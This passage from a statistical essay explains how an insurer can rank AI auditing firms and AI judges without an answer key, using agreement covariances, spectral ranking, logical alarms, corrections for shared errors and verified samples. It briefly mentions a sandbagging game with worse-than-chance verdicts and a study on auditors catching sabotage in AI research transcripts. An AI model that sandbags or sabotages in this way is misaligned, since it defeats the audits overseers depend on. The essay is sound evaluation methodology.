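The covariance of two firms' flags is the share of checks that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their flags were unrelated. A and B both flag 59 of the 400 checks, or 14.75%. A flags 27.5% of checks and B flags 25%, so if their flags were unrelated, both would flag 0.275 × 0.25 = 6.875% of checks. The covariance is 0.1475 − 0.06875 = 0.07875.

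Under conditional independence, the share of checks that both firms flag is p × sA × sB + (1 − p) × fA × fB. Subtracting the product of their overall flag rates and simplifying gives

covariance of A and B = p(1 − p) × JA × JB.

This makes sense because the firms' flags are related only through the real problems that both tend to flag. If either firm flags at random, the covariance is zero. The three covariances in the insurer's comparison are:

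- A and B: 0.1875 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.07875
- A and C: 0.1875 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.065625
- B and C: 0.1875 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.05625

The insurer knows only the results on the right, which it has calculated from the verdicts. To isolate a firm, it multiplies the two covariances that involve that firm and divides by the third. The other firms' J values cancel, which leaves p(1 − p) × J²:

- A: 0.07875 × 0.065625 / 0.05625 = 0.091875
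- B: 0.07875 × 0.05625 / 0.065625 = 0.0675
- C: 0.065625 × 0.05625 / 0.07875 = 0.046875

Since p(1 − p) is the same for every firm, the insurer gets the correct order, A, B, C, without verifying anything.

This order depends on few checks, which is a little alarming. A ranks above B only because A's flags are more closely related to C's. A and C flag 17 checks that B doesn't, while B and C flag 11 that A doesn't. Chance would account for about 2 of that difference of 6, because A flags more checks overall. So in a single comparison of 400 checks, B would rank above A about 20% of the time. This is much better than scoring the firms against the majority, which puts them in the wrong order about 40% of the time.

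J also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which may not suit the insurer. Firms D and E from the earlier example have J values of 0.70 and 0.65, so this method would rank D first, even though E is cheaper when a miss costs no more than a false alarm. To weight errors by its own costs, the insurer needs each firm's sensitivity and specificity separately.

For that it needs one more number, the three-way moment. For each check, it counts a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, subtracts each firm's overall flag rate from its verdict, and multiplies the three results together. The average over all the checks is

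p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × JA × JB × JC,

or 0.0196875 here. Squaring this and dividing by the product of the three covariances removes every J:

0.0196875² / (0.07875 × 0.065625 × 0.05625) = 4/3 = (1 − 2p)² / p(1 − p).

The right-hand side equals 1/(p(1 − p)) − 4, so p(1 − p) is 3/16, or 0.1875, and p is either 0.25 or 0.75. If the firms are better than chance, a positive three-way moment means problems are in the minority, so p is 0.25. Firm A's J is then the square root of 0.091875/0.1875, which is 0.7. Its flag rate of 0.275 equals f + p × J, so f is 0.275 − 0.175 = 0.1. Its specificity is therefore 0.90, and its sensitivity is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.80. The same steps give sensitivities of 0.70 for B and 0.60 for C, and a specificity of 0.90 for both.

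These results are exact only because the example uses average counts. In a real set of 400 checks, the typical chance error in the three-way moment would be almost 30% of its value, compared with 14% to 19% for the covariances. The insurer should therefore trust its prevalence estimates less than the covariances.

Pepe and Janes (2005) derived formulas of this kind in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* to show how the model turns associations between tests into accuracy estimates. But they advised against using the approach in practice, because the estimates have no basis if conditional independence fails. Others still use it and argue for independence case by case. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, justifies the assumption by noting that the three typhoid tests detect different targets. An audit organiser could similarly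 pick firms that work in different ways.

### Ranking more than three firms

With seven firms, the insurer could calculate each firm's J from any of 15 pairs of the others, and chance would make the 15 answers differ. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) combine all the covariances at once in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. Their method is easiest to see with the insurer's three firms:

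| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.091875) | 0.07875 | 0.065625 |
| B | 0.07875 | (0.0675) | 0.05625 |
| C | 0.065625 | 0.05625 | (0.046875) |

Every entry is p(1 − p) times the J of the firm in its row times the J of the firm in its column. A firm's actual covariance with itself also includes its random errors, so Parisi and colleagues ignore those values and fill in the diagonal, shown in brackets, with numbers that fit the rest of the table. The resulting table is rank-one, meaning that a single list of numbers generates all of it. That list can be recovered as the table's leading eigenvector, which here is about (0.667, 0.572, 0.477), in the same proportions as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Sorting the eigenvector's entries ranks the firms. The method is called spectral ranking because a table's set of eigenvalues is known as its spectrum.

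The method assumes that the firms' errors are conditionally independent and that the checks are a random sample from one population. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers (programs that answer yes/no questions), some of them worse than guessing, on 600 questions. The method ranked the most accurate classifier first in at least 80% of runs and in the top five in more than 99%. This held even when a third of the classifiers were set up to give coordinated answers unrelated to the truth.

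They then ran 33 real machine-learning programs on 17 data sets from fields such as medicine and finance. They mostly tested whether the method helped combine the programs' answers, not whether it ranked all 33 correctly. EM always improves the likelihood at each step, but it can get stuck on estimates that are only better than nearby ones. On some data sets with many poor programs, starting EM from the majority vote gave bad results, which starting from the spectral answer avoided. Where errors were close to independent, both starting points worked about equally well.

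In the data sets with sparse or very detailed inputs, many programs made identical errors, so the assumptions failed. The spectral start still did at least as well as the majority vote, but that is weak evidence that either method could be trusted to rank auditing firms. Buyers also won't have 33 firms to compare, let alone 100. Afshar, Chen and colleagues (2024) have since extended the idea to related predictors in *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data*.

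### The mirror image

The equation for prevalence had two solutions, 0.25 and 0.75, and the verdicts can't tell the insurer which is right. In the mirror-image solution, 300 of the 400 checks hide a real problem and all three firms are worse than chance:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mirror-image sensitivity | Mirror-image specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
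| Firm B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Firm C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Both solutions predict the same verdicts, because swapping the meanings of "problem" and "sound" doesn't change which firms agree. But the mirror-image solution reverses the ranking, so the most accurate firm appears to be the least accurate.

The insurer has to rule one of them out using something other than the verdicts. Hui and Walter suggest relying on prior knowledge that an established test is better than chance. Parisi and colleagues assume most of the classifiers beat chance. If one of three firms is worse than chance, its flags will be negatively correlated with both of the others', so the insurer can tell that it is the odd one out. But the insurer can conclude that this firm is the bad one only if it believes most firms beat chance.

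This is a weak requirement, because a firm only has to flag a larger share of the checks that have a real problem than of those that don't. I expect most auditing firms to meet it on ordinary checks, but they may not on hard ones.

In the sandbagging game described earlier, the auditing team's first verdicts give a J of −0.5. That game was too small to prove much, but if three firms really were worse than chance, ranking them by agreement alone would reverse their order.

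NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* describes an experiment that shows how the choice of solution can go wrong. It is part of the documentation for a software package that scores graders without an answer key. Three language models, now several generations old, judged whether each of 281 worked answers to arithmetic problems contained a mistake, and 237 of the answers did. The table compares the models' true scores with the estimates made from their verdicts alone.

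| | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 8.9% | 8.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Mistral's model | 11.0% | 13.4% | 97.7% | 103.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.0% | 92.8% | 47.7% | 49.6% |

The estimates rank the graders correctly by J, with GPT-4 Turbo first and Gemini Pro, which was slightly worse than chance, last. Assuming that most graders beat chance selects these estimates over their mirror image, since two of the three did. *Can We Trust This Evaluation? (2026)* instead selects the estimates that agree more with the majority votes, though its measure of uncertainty is the same for both. Here that rule would have selected the mirror image and wrongly ranked Gemini Pro first, because the majority found mistakes in only 45 of the 281 graded solutions.

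One specificity estimate in the table exceeds 100%, which is impossible. NTQR treats such a result as a useful warning that the assumption of independent errors has failed, but the graders' errors here were almost independent. Two of the graders were so close to chance that even tiny coincidences affected the estimates. The covariance between Gemini Pro and Mistral's model was about −0.002, less than half its typical chance error, so the correct order was partly luck.

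### What disagreement proves by itself

An insurer can prove a few things without assuming that the firms' errors are independent. Suppose it requires every firm to answer at least 90% of the 400 checks correctly. Three firms that met this standard would make at most 40 errors each, or 120 in total. But A, B and C disagree on about 145 checks, and at least one firm must be wrong on each. At least one of the three firms therefore falls short, whatever the correct answers are and however the firms' errors are related.

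*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning by listing every score compatible with a firm's verdicts instead of estimating a single score. If a firm answers ten checks, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of real problems, the number it correctly flags and the number it correctly leaves unflagged. Once we see that it flagged four, only 35 remain, because anywhere from 0 to 4 of its flags may be right and anywhere from 0 to 6 of the other checks may have missed a problem (5 × 7). Comparing firms check by check rules out more combinations.

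He demonstrates an alarm on two graders, GPT-4 and a group of researchers, who had each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chosen the first, the second or a tie. There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct answers among these three options. For every one, the graders' totals implied that at least one grader was no more than 46% accurate on at least one option. Judged by the votes of other human experts, GPT-4 was only about 14% accurate on ties, so the 46% limit was correct but very loose.

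This example needed only each grader's totals, but the insurer also needs to know which checks A, B and C each flagged. They flag 110, 100 and 90 checks, and all three could be at least 90% accurate if those flags mostly fell on the same checks. The alarm goes off only because the insurer can see that the flags overlap too little for that. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers (2024)* describes a version of the alarm for yes/no questions and lets the user decide how much disagreement is too much.

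The alarm goes off only if at least one firm has fallen short, provided that the questions have correct answers. But Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) acknowledges that the alarm can't identify which firm, so it can't produce a ranking. It also can't detect when firms agree on the wrong answer. If all three firms had flagged the same 100 checks, any score from 0% to 100% would have been possible.

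When the alarm does go off, the problem may be the questions. If there is no correct answer to whether a safety chief has real power, the firms' disagreement about it isn't evidence against any of them. The insurer could apply the same reasoning to its expert panel. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from disagreeing experts should report the highest accuracy that all of them could have had. That would be more informative than reporting that they agreed 80% of the time.

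### Testing AI evaluators without labels

Much of the recent work on these methods is about AI judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. This work is relevant to auditing firms because they may use AI judges themselves. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models (2026)* points out that such judges often share training data, designs and prompts, which makes them a hard case for the Dawid–Skene model.

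Another difficulty arises when the truth isn't really yes or no. *AGORA (2026)* examines judges who rate quality on a scale. The Dawid–Skene model sorts items into a few distinct classes, but quality may vary continuously. The fitted model is then only the closest approximation those classes allow, and part of the error remains however many items the judges rate. The same could happen with audit checks. A safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts and one that fails every time might both count as real problems, although firms would find the second much more easily.

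*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (De Wynter, 2026) instead tests a single evaluator that claims to know why its label is right. The evaluator labels an item, then produces and labels a similar one. After it has committed to both, a verifier randomly chooses to check either whether the two items match on each criterion or whether the full set of criteria gives the same result for both. An evaluator that doesn't know why its label is right can prepare for one check but not both. De Wynter proves that such an evaluator goes undetected for r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or one in 64 after three rounds.

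In an experiment with artificial data, OpenAI's o3-mini model passed three rounds on 81% of items when it had the right criteria, and on 28% when the items followed other rules. For a simple decision tree, the rates were 100% and about 5%. The pass rate therefore distinguishes knowledge from bluffing fairly well, but 28% is far more than one in 64, so an organiser should look at the pass rate over many items rather than any single pass.

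The proof assumes that a known set of criteria and a rule for combining them determine the correct label. Some audit checks might meet this assumption, such as whether a published safety framework contains every element that a law requires. But the method tests whether an evaluator understands the criteria, and a firm can understand what counts as a broken safeguard yet lack the skill to break one.

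## Correcting for shared errors with a few verified answers

Estimating accuracy from agreement works only if the firms make errors independently. Real firms will share some errors, and if two of them share more with each other than with the third, the insurer can rank the best firm last. The insurer can't detect this from the three firms' verdicts alone and has to verify some of the checks, more of them than one might hope.

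### Why firms make the same mistakes

The most obvious reason firms share errors is that they use the same tools. Two firms might buy the same library of attacks, or run the same public test suite, as Firms F and G did. They might also use the same AI judge to decide whether a safeguard has failed, and would then share its mistakes even if they had designed their attacks separately.

Limited access can have the same effect. If the developer doesn't let any firm see a model's written reasoning, every firm will tend to miss the problems that show up only there. Giving every firm the same access makes the comparison fair, but it also gives them the same blind spots.

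Some problems are also harder for every firm to find, such as a safeguard that fails once in 50 attempts. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* makes the same point about medical tests, which may all do worse on mild cases of a disease.

Firms can also share false alarms. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, discuss tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease that can cause blood in the urine. An uninfected patient may have blood in the urine for another reason, and two tests that work in similar ways could then both wrongly report an infection. Two auditing firms could likewise both flag an odd but harmless habit.

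### Nine AI judges with about two votes

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI auditing firms share errors, but there are good measurements for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven companies to judge the same items. For two of the three main datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For the third, they chose the better of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

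For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. A formula from survey statistics then converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation).

On the first dataset the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. The other two datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.391 the equivalent number stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

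The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the first dataset. Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy. On the second dataset, the best judge was right more often than the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items of the first dataset, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An insurer that treats a unanimous verdict as settled could likewise underestimate the chance that it is wrong.

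Requiring each firm to use a different company's model probably isn't enough to avoid shared errors. Judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different companies, and the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

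Some of the shared errors may not be errors. The people often disagreed about these sentences, and about half of the mistakes on items that all nine judges got wrong came from answering "contradiction" too readily. The judges may count more things as contradictions than most people do. But Kohli also tested the judges on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers with a fixed correct choice, and they were worth only 2.0 votes on those. Newer models might share fewer errors, but the study gives no evidence that they would.

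Auditing firms employ people, which should help a little. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would have been worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three main datasets. This estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable. Even people shared quite a lot of errors. Firms that combine human staff with AI judges presumably fall between all-human and all-AI panels.

Combining the judges' votes more cleverly didn't solve the problem. The Dawid–Skene model scored 70.7% on the first dataset, slightly worse than a plain majority, and 89.5% on the third, slightly better. Even weighting the judges by their known accuracy gave almost no improvement. Outside evidence seems more promising. elmerdata's *9 Judges, 2 Votes* summarises an August 2026 paper by Shu in which a panel received an external signal, such as the result of running a test suite. Accuracy improved by 10 to 23 percentage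 points on the items that split the panel, and not at all on the others.

### How a shared tool reverses the ranking

Suppose Firms B and C start using the same tool. Their accuracy doesn't change, so B still misses 30 of the 100 real problems and C misses 40. But they now miss 22 of the same problems, instead of the 12 expected if their errors were independent, and raise 9 of the same false alarms instead of 3. The correlation between their errors is 0.38, which is not extreme, since it is slightly below that of the average pair of judges in Apple's first dataset.

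The tool increases the number of checks that both B and C flag by 16, of which 10 are real problems and 6 are false alarms. Since 16/400 is 0.04, the covariance of their flags rises from 0.05625 to 0.09625. The other two covariances stay the same, because A doesn't use the tool.

The calculation that isolates A now gives a much lower result:

0.07875 × 0.065625 / 0.09625 = 0.054.

Without the shared tool this came to 0.092. The inflated covariance is on the bottom of A's fraction but on the top of B's and C's, so A's result falls while theirs rise. The same thing happens if the insurer scores the firms against the majority:

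| | Result from covariances, independent errors | Result from covariances, shared tool | Error rate against the majority, independent errors | Error rate against the majority, shared tool | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.092 | 0.054 | 11.25% | 15.25% | 12.5% |
| Firm B | 0.068 | 0.116 | 11.75% | 7.75% | 15.0% |
| Firm C | 0.047 | 0.080 | 13.25% | 9.25% | 17.5% |

Both methods now put the firms in the order B, C, A. When B and C make the same mistake, they outvote A, and the majority method counts A's correct answer as an error. A now disagrees with the majority on 61 checks instead of 45, and B on 31 instead of 47.

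Much less sharing than this is enough to misrank A. With the covariance method, A falls behind B once B and C's covariance exceeds A and C's. That takes an addition of only 0.0094, or fewer than four extra checks that both B and C flag. A falls behind C once the addition passes 0.0225, or nine checks. Majority scoring is more fragile, since A falls behind B after one extra check and behind C after four.

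If all three firms used the tool, and it added 0.04 to every covariance, both methods would still rank them A, B, C, though the firms would look more accurate than they are. Shared errors can change the ranking only when some pairs share more of them than others. In Apple's first dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so judges can share errors very unevenly even when they have no known tool in common.

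The organiser should therefore ask every firm which tools, test suites and AI judges it used. If B and C name the same tool, the organiser should give their agreement less weight. But the firms can't disclose similarities they don't know about, such as two AI judges trained on much the same data.

### Why a better model isn't enough

The insurer might expect the latent class model to warn it that something is wrong. But with three firms the model has seven unknowns and seven independent counts, so it can usually fit the verdicts perfectly whether or not the errors are independent. In the shared-tool example, the model reproduces the average number of checks with each of the eight combinations of verdicts by choosing these values:

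| | True sensitivity | Sensitivity if errors were independent | True specificity | Specificity if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 80% | 71% | 90% | 85% |
| Firm B | 70% | 89% | 90% | 93% |
| Firm C | 60% | 76% | 90% | 93% |

The estimated prevalence is 22%, close to the true 25%. None of these numbers looks suspicious, and nothing in the verdicts contradicts them.

There are several ways to build shared errors into the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes fixed-effect models, which add a term for each pair of tests that might err together. The chance that B and C both flag a real problem then becomes the product of their sensitivities plus this term. A similar term for sound checks brings the total to nine unknowns, which is too many to estimate from seven counts.

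Another approach is the random effects model, in which every check has its own difficulty. As Koukounari and colleagues set it out, the chance that a firm flags a real problem is

Φ(β + σu).

Here Φ uses the normal curve to turn any number into a probability, β reflects the firm's skill, u is how much easier this problem is than average, and σ is how much ease matters. The firm's overall sensitivity is Φ(β / √(1 + σ²)). With β at 1.19 and σ at 1, a firm would find 88% of problems of average difficulty, 21% of problems two standard deviations harder, and 80% overall. Since u is the same for every firm, they all tend to miss the hard problems.

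The finite mixture model instead assumes that some problems are so obvious that every firm finds them, and that the firms make independent errors on the rest. If half of the problems are obvious and a firm finds 60% of the others, its sensitivity is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80% again. The same assumptions apply to sound checks.

Both models are reasonable descriptions of an audit, but they can produce different accuracy estimates from the same verdicts. In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed that choosing the wrong model of shared errors can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, measures of model fit may not distinguish the right model from the wrong one. According to Koukounari and colleagues, the two kinds of sharing are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Buyers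 of AI audits will usually face this problem, because each firm counts as one test and they will rarely have ten firms.

General tests of fit don't solve the insurer's problem either, as the title of Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues' paper, *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, indicates. Albert and Dodd advised reporting "a range of estimates from various models", along with their standard errors. This is more honest than reporting one model's answer, but the range may not contain the true value. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard compared four models on simulated data in which some patients always received correct results. With large samples, all four tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity.

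### What verified checks add to the model

Albert and Dodd proposed a way out in a second paper, published in 2008. The researcher establishes the correct answer for some of the cases and fits the model to all of them, verified and unverified together. They called this semi-latent modelling, because the correct answer is hidden for only part of the data. For the insurer it would work like this:

1. Choose a model of the firms' errors and guess its values. The model then gives the probability of each combination of verdicts on a check that hides a real problem, and another probability for a sound check.
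2. For each unverified check, allow for both possibilities. Its contribution to the likelihood is p × P(verdicts if there is a problem) + (1 − p) × P(verdicts if there is none), where p is the prevalence.
3. For each verified check, keep only the half that turned out to be true. A real problem contributes p × P(verdicts if there is a problem), and a sound check contributes (1 − p) × P(verdicts if there is none).
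4. Multiply the contributions of all 400 checks, and look for the values that make the result as large as possible.

The insurer can verify checks with some combinations of verdicts more often than others without having to weight the verified checks, as long as it chooses which checks to verify using only the verdicts and chance.

The third step can distinguish between models that fit the verdicts equally well. In the shared-tool example, A is the only firm to flag about 42 of the 400 checks, and the independent-error and shared-tool models both predict this number. But they make different predictions about what an investigator would find. The independent-error model implies that only 4% of A's lone flags are real problems, because B and C appear so accurate that they would rarely both miss one. The correct figure is 41%.

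Suppose the insurer verifies eight of A's lone flags and finds that three are real problems and five are false alarms. Each real problem is about 10.6 times as probable under the shared-tool model as under the independent one, and each false alarm is about 0.61 times as probable. Together, the eight results favour the shared-tool model by about 100 to 1. Changing the independent model's values could improve its fit to the verified checks, but would worsen its fit to the unverified ones.

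Albert and Dodd found that with even a small percentage of verified cases, the estimates no longer depended much on which model of shared errors the researcher assumed, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*. The paper applied the method to a study of digital radiography for gastric cancer.

Their simulations used six equally accurate tests, so there were no differences in accuracy to rank. Koukounari and colleagues simulated tests that differed in accuracy, at a range of prevalences. They concluded that the models fitted poorly when infection was rare, and that some cases then had to be verified to improve the estimates. This matters for audits of careful developers, whose systems may have few problems.

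The same small percentage can also mean very different amounts of evidence. In a medical study of several thousand patients, 5% might be a few hundred verified cases. For the insurer, 5% is 20 checks, and about five of those would turn up a real problem. Five problems are hardly enough to estimate any firm's sensitivity, whichever model the insurer uses.

### A simpler correction

The insurer can also correct for shared errors without modelling them. It scores the firms against the majority on all 400 checks, uses a random sample of verified checks to estimate how wrong those scores are, and adjusts them. This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining many easily obtained predictions (here, the majority verdicts) with a few correct answers. Survey statisticians have long used nearly the same calculation, called the "difference estimator".

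For each verified check, the insurer writes down one number for each firm:

- 0 if the majority was right, because the firm's mark was then correct;
- +1 if the firm sided with a majority that was wrong, because the firm made an error that majority scoring missed;
- −1 if the firm was right and the majority was wrong, because majority scoring counted an error that the firm didn't make.

The average of these numbers is the correction, which the insurer adds to the firm's error rate against the majority. With the shared tool, the corrections come out like this on average:

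| | Error rate against the majority | Expected correction | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 0.1525 | −0.0275 | 0.125 |
| Firm B | 0.0775 | +0.0725 | 0.150 |
| Firm C | 0.0925 | +0.0825 | 0.175 |

The corrected rates match the true ones, so they rank the firms correctly. The correction works no matter how the firms' errors are related, because the majority is wrong about as often in a random sample as in the full set of checks. The insurer doesn't need to know which firms share a tool, or whether any do.

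The correction depends on the verified answers being correct. If the expert panel used the same tool as B and C, it would confirm many of their shared mistakes, and the correction would be too small.

### What 80 verified checks can settle

The table shows averages, and a single sample could give quite different results because the whole correction depends on the few verified checks where the majority was wrong. Suppose the insurer verifies a random 80 of the 400 checks. With the shared tool, the majority is wrong on about 40 of the 400, so the sample will include about eight of its mistakes. A will typically be right on about five of those eight, and B and C on about one each.

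Each firm's corrected error rate then has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 3 percentage points. B's expected correction is 7.25 points and C's is 8.25, so the insurer will usually learn that majority scoring understated both firms' error rates. This is useful in itself, because it gives the insurer a reason to distrust its earlier ranking.

Ranking the firms correctly is harder, because A's true error rate is only 2.5 points lower than B's, while the difference between their corrected rates has a standard error of 5.5 points. The correction would rank A above B about two thirds of the time and above C about 83% of the time. Majority scoring alone would almost never rank A above B, so the correction is a big improvement, but the ranking is still far from certain.

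The insurer could also ignore the majority and count each firm's errors on the 80 verified checks. This does slightly better, ranking A above B about 70% of the time and A above C about 85% of the time.

This is because Firm C has the deciding vote whenever A and B disagree. If C takes the wrong side, majority scoring credits the wrong firm, and the correction has to remove an error from one firm and add one to the other. Each such mistake changes the difference between their error counts by two, which makes the result more variable. The correction beats a simple count only if C takes the wrong side in fewer than about a quarter of the disagreements between A and B. With the shared tool, C takes the wrong side in 34% of them. Even with independent errors, it would do so in 22%, so the correction would barely help.

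A compromise is to give the majority scores partial weight. In this example the best weight is about one third, which lowers the standard error of the comparison between A and B to 4.5 points, from 4.8 with a simple count. The insurer would have to estimate the weight from the same 80 checks, so the gain could be even smaller.

The majority scores are more useful for estimating one firm's error rate. A simple count on 80 checks has a standard error of 3.3 points for A, 3.6 for B and 3.8 for C, and the correction reduces these to 3.2, 3.1 and 3.1. C's estimate improves the most because C makes the most errors. As a rough rule, the correction helps when the majority is wrong less often than the firm. The majority's error rate here is 10.1%, not far below A's 12.5%.

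Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. A similar limit probably applies to auditing firms, since the majority vote of three firms isn't much better than the best of them.

Using agreement alone would be better value than verifying checks if the insurer knew that the firms' errors were independent. In that case, the covariance method ranks A above B about 80% of the time without any verification, which is better than counting errors on 80 verified checks. With the shared tool, however, it nearly always ranks B above A. The insurer pays to verify 80 checks partly to find out which of these situations it is in.

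If the insurer only wants to rank these firms on this set of checks, it can learn much more from the same 80 checks by using them all where the firms disagree. With the shared tool, that is about 129 of the 400. Counting errors on 80 of those will rank A above B about 90% of the time and A above C more than 99% of the time. But the insurer will learn nothing about the roughly four real problems that all three firms missed, or the false alarm that all three may have raised.

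## Turning estimates into a ranking

If the insurer publishes a ranking of the firms by estimated accuracy, another 400 checks might change the order. A firm that lost business because of its rank could fairly ask how sure the insurer was. That depends mostly on how many real problems the firms had a chance to find, and on whether they all faced the same ones.

### How many real problems a ranking needs

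Suppose experts eventually establish the correct answer to all 400 checks. Firm A turns out to have found 80 of the 100 real problems and Firm B 70, so A leads by 0.10 in sensitivity. Some doubt remains about which firm is better, because the insurer wants to know how they will do on future audits, and these 100 problems are only a sample of what they might face. If the firms' errors are independent, the standard error of A's lead is

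√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.06.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −0.02 to 0.22. It includes zero, so the order remains uncertain at the 95% level. If the insurer repeated the comparison with new problems, A's lead would be statistically significant at that level less than 40% of the time.

It is better to do this calculation before hiring anyone. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real difference at the 95% level (statisticians call this 80% power), the insurer needs about

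(1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

real problems, where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities it expects. The 1.96 comes from the 95% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Sensitivities compared | Real problems needed | Checks needed if a quarter hide a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.60 (A and C) | 80 | 310 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 (A and B) | 290 | 1,160 |
| 0.70 and 0.60 (B and C) | 350 | 1,410 |
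| 0.80 and 0.75 | 1,090 | 4,360 |

The insurer can therefore separate A from C with its 400 checks, but it would need nearly three times as many to separate A from B. If it planted more problems, it would have to pay for fewer sound checks, although it needs some to measure false alarms.

Shared errors help here, unlike in the estimates based on agreement. If A and B both tend to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones, they differ on fewer problems, so chance affects the gap between them less. If their findings overlapped on 63 of the 100 problems, instead of the 56 expected with independent errors, about 180 real problems would be enough.

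Taking many problems from each developer makes the comparison less precise. Firm A might do unusually well against Firm B at one developer because its staff know that kind of system. If the 100 problems come from ten developers, and the firms' relative results on two problems at the same developer have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 problems give about as much information as 53 independent ones.

The insurer could pool three yearly rounds to get 300 problems, but by then a firm may have replaced the staff and tools behind its oldest results. Ranking individual auditors would be even harder. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people completed one to ten audits each, too few to rank them.

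### Allowing for luck

Suppose a new firm, H, has audited one system and found 9 of its 10 real problems. Its 90% beats A's 80%, but a lucky result is much more likely with ten problems than with a hundred. Shrinkage allows for this by moving every firm's result towards the average, and moving it further when there is less evidence about the firm:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (firm's result − average).

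The weight w is the variance between firms' true sensitivities, divided by the sum of that variance and the chance variance in the firm's result. If firms' true sensitivities average 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the variance between firms is 0.01. The chance variance is roughly 0.7 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.021 for H and a tenth of that for A, so w is 0.32 for H and 0.83 for A. Their adjusted estimates are 76% for H and 78% for A, so A again ranks above H.

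Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend shrinkage as a central part of their approach in *League tables and their limitations*, a critique of rankings of schools, hospitals and surgeons. One of their examples covers 17 heart surgeons from a New York State table that published death rates by name. Ordinary 95% intervals put three surgeons clearly above or below the state's average death rate. After shrinkage, only one was still clearly different.

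With only a handful of auditing firms, it is hard to be sure how much to shrink their estimates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had this difficulty with a small group of schools, estimating the variance between schools at 4.06 with a standard error of 3.2. Shrinkage also treats the firms as members of one population. If H is a specialist research lab and most of the others are accountants, the accountants' average may be a poor guide to H's skill. I would shrink H's estimate towards those of other research labs if there were enough of them, and otherwise run more checks on H before ranking it.

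### How sure is each place?

The insurer can find out how secure each place is by simulation:

1. For each firm, draw a sensitivity at random from the values that fit its results, with likelier values coming up more often.
2. Sort the firms by these sensitivities.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each firm takes each place.

If the insurer hasn't verified every check, each repetition should also draw plausible answers for the unverified ones. Otherwise the simulation will treat guesses as facts and make the ranking look too certain.

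With all 400 answers known and no shrinkage, the results are roughly as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | 95% interval for its place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 95% | 5% | under 1% | 1 to 2 |
| Firm B | 5% | 88% | 7% | 1 to 3 |
| Firm C | under 1% | 7% | 93% | 2 to 3 |

B's interval covers every place in the ranking, but the table still shows that A is very probably the best of the three, which a bare list would not. B has a 5% chance of being best. This is lower than the 14% given earlier for total errors, because all three firms have the same specificity and their false alarms only add noise to the total. If misses were weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms, B's chance would again be close to 5%.

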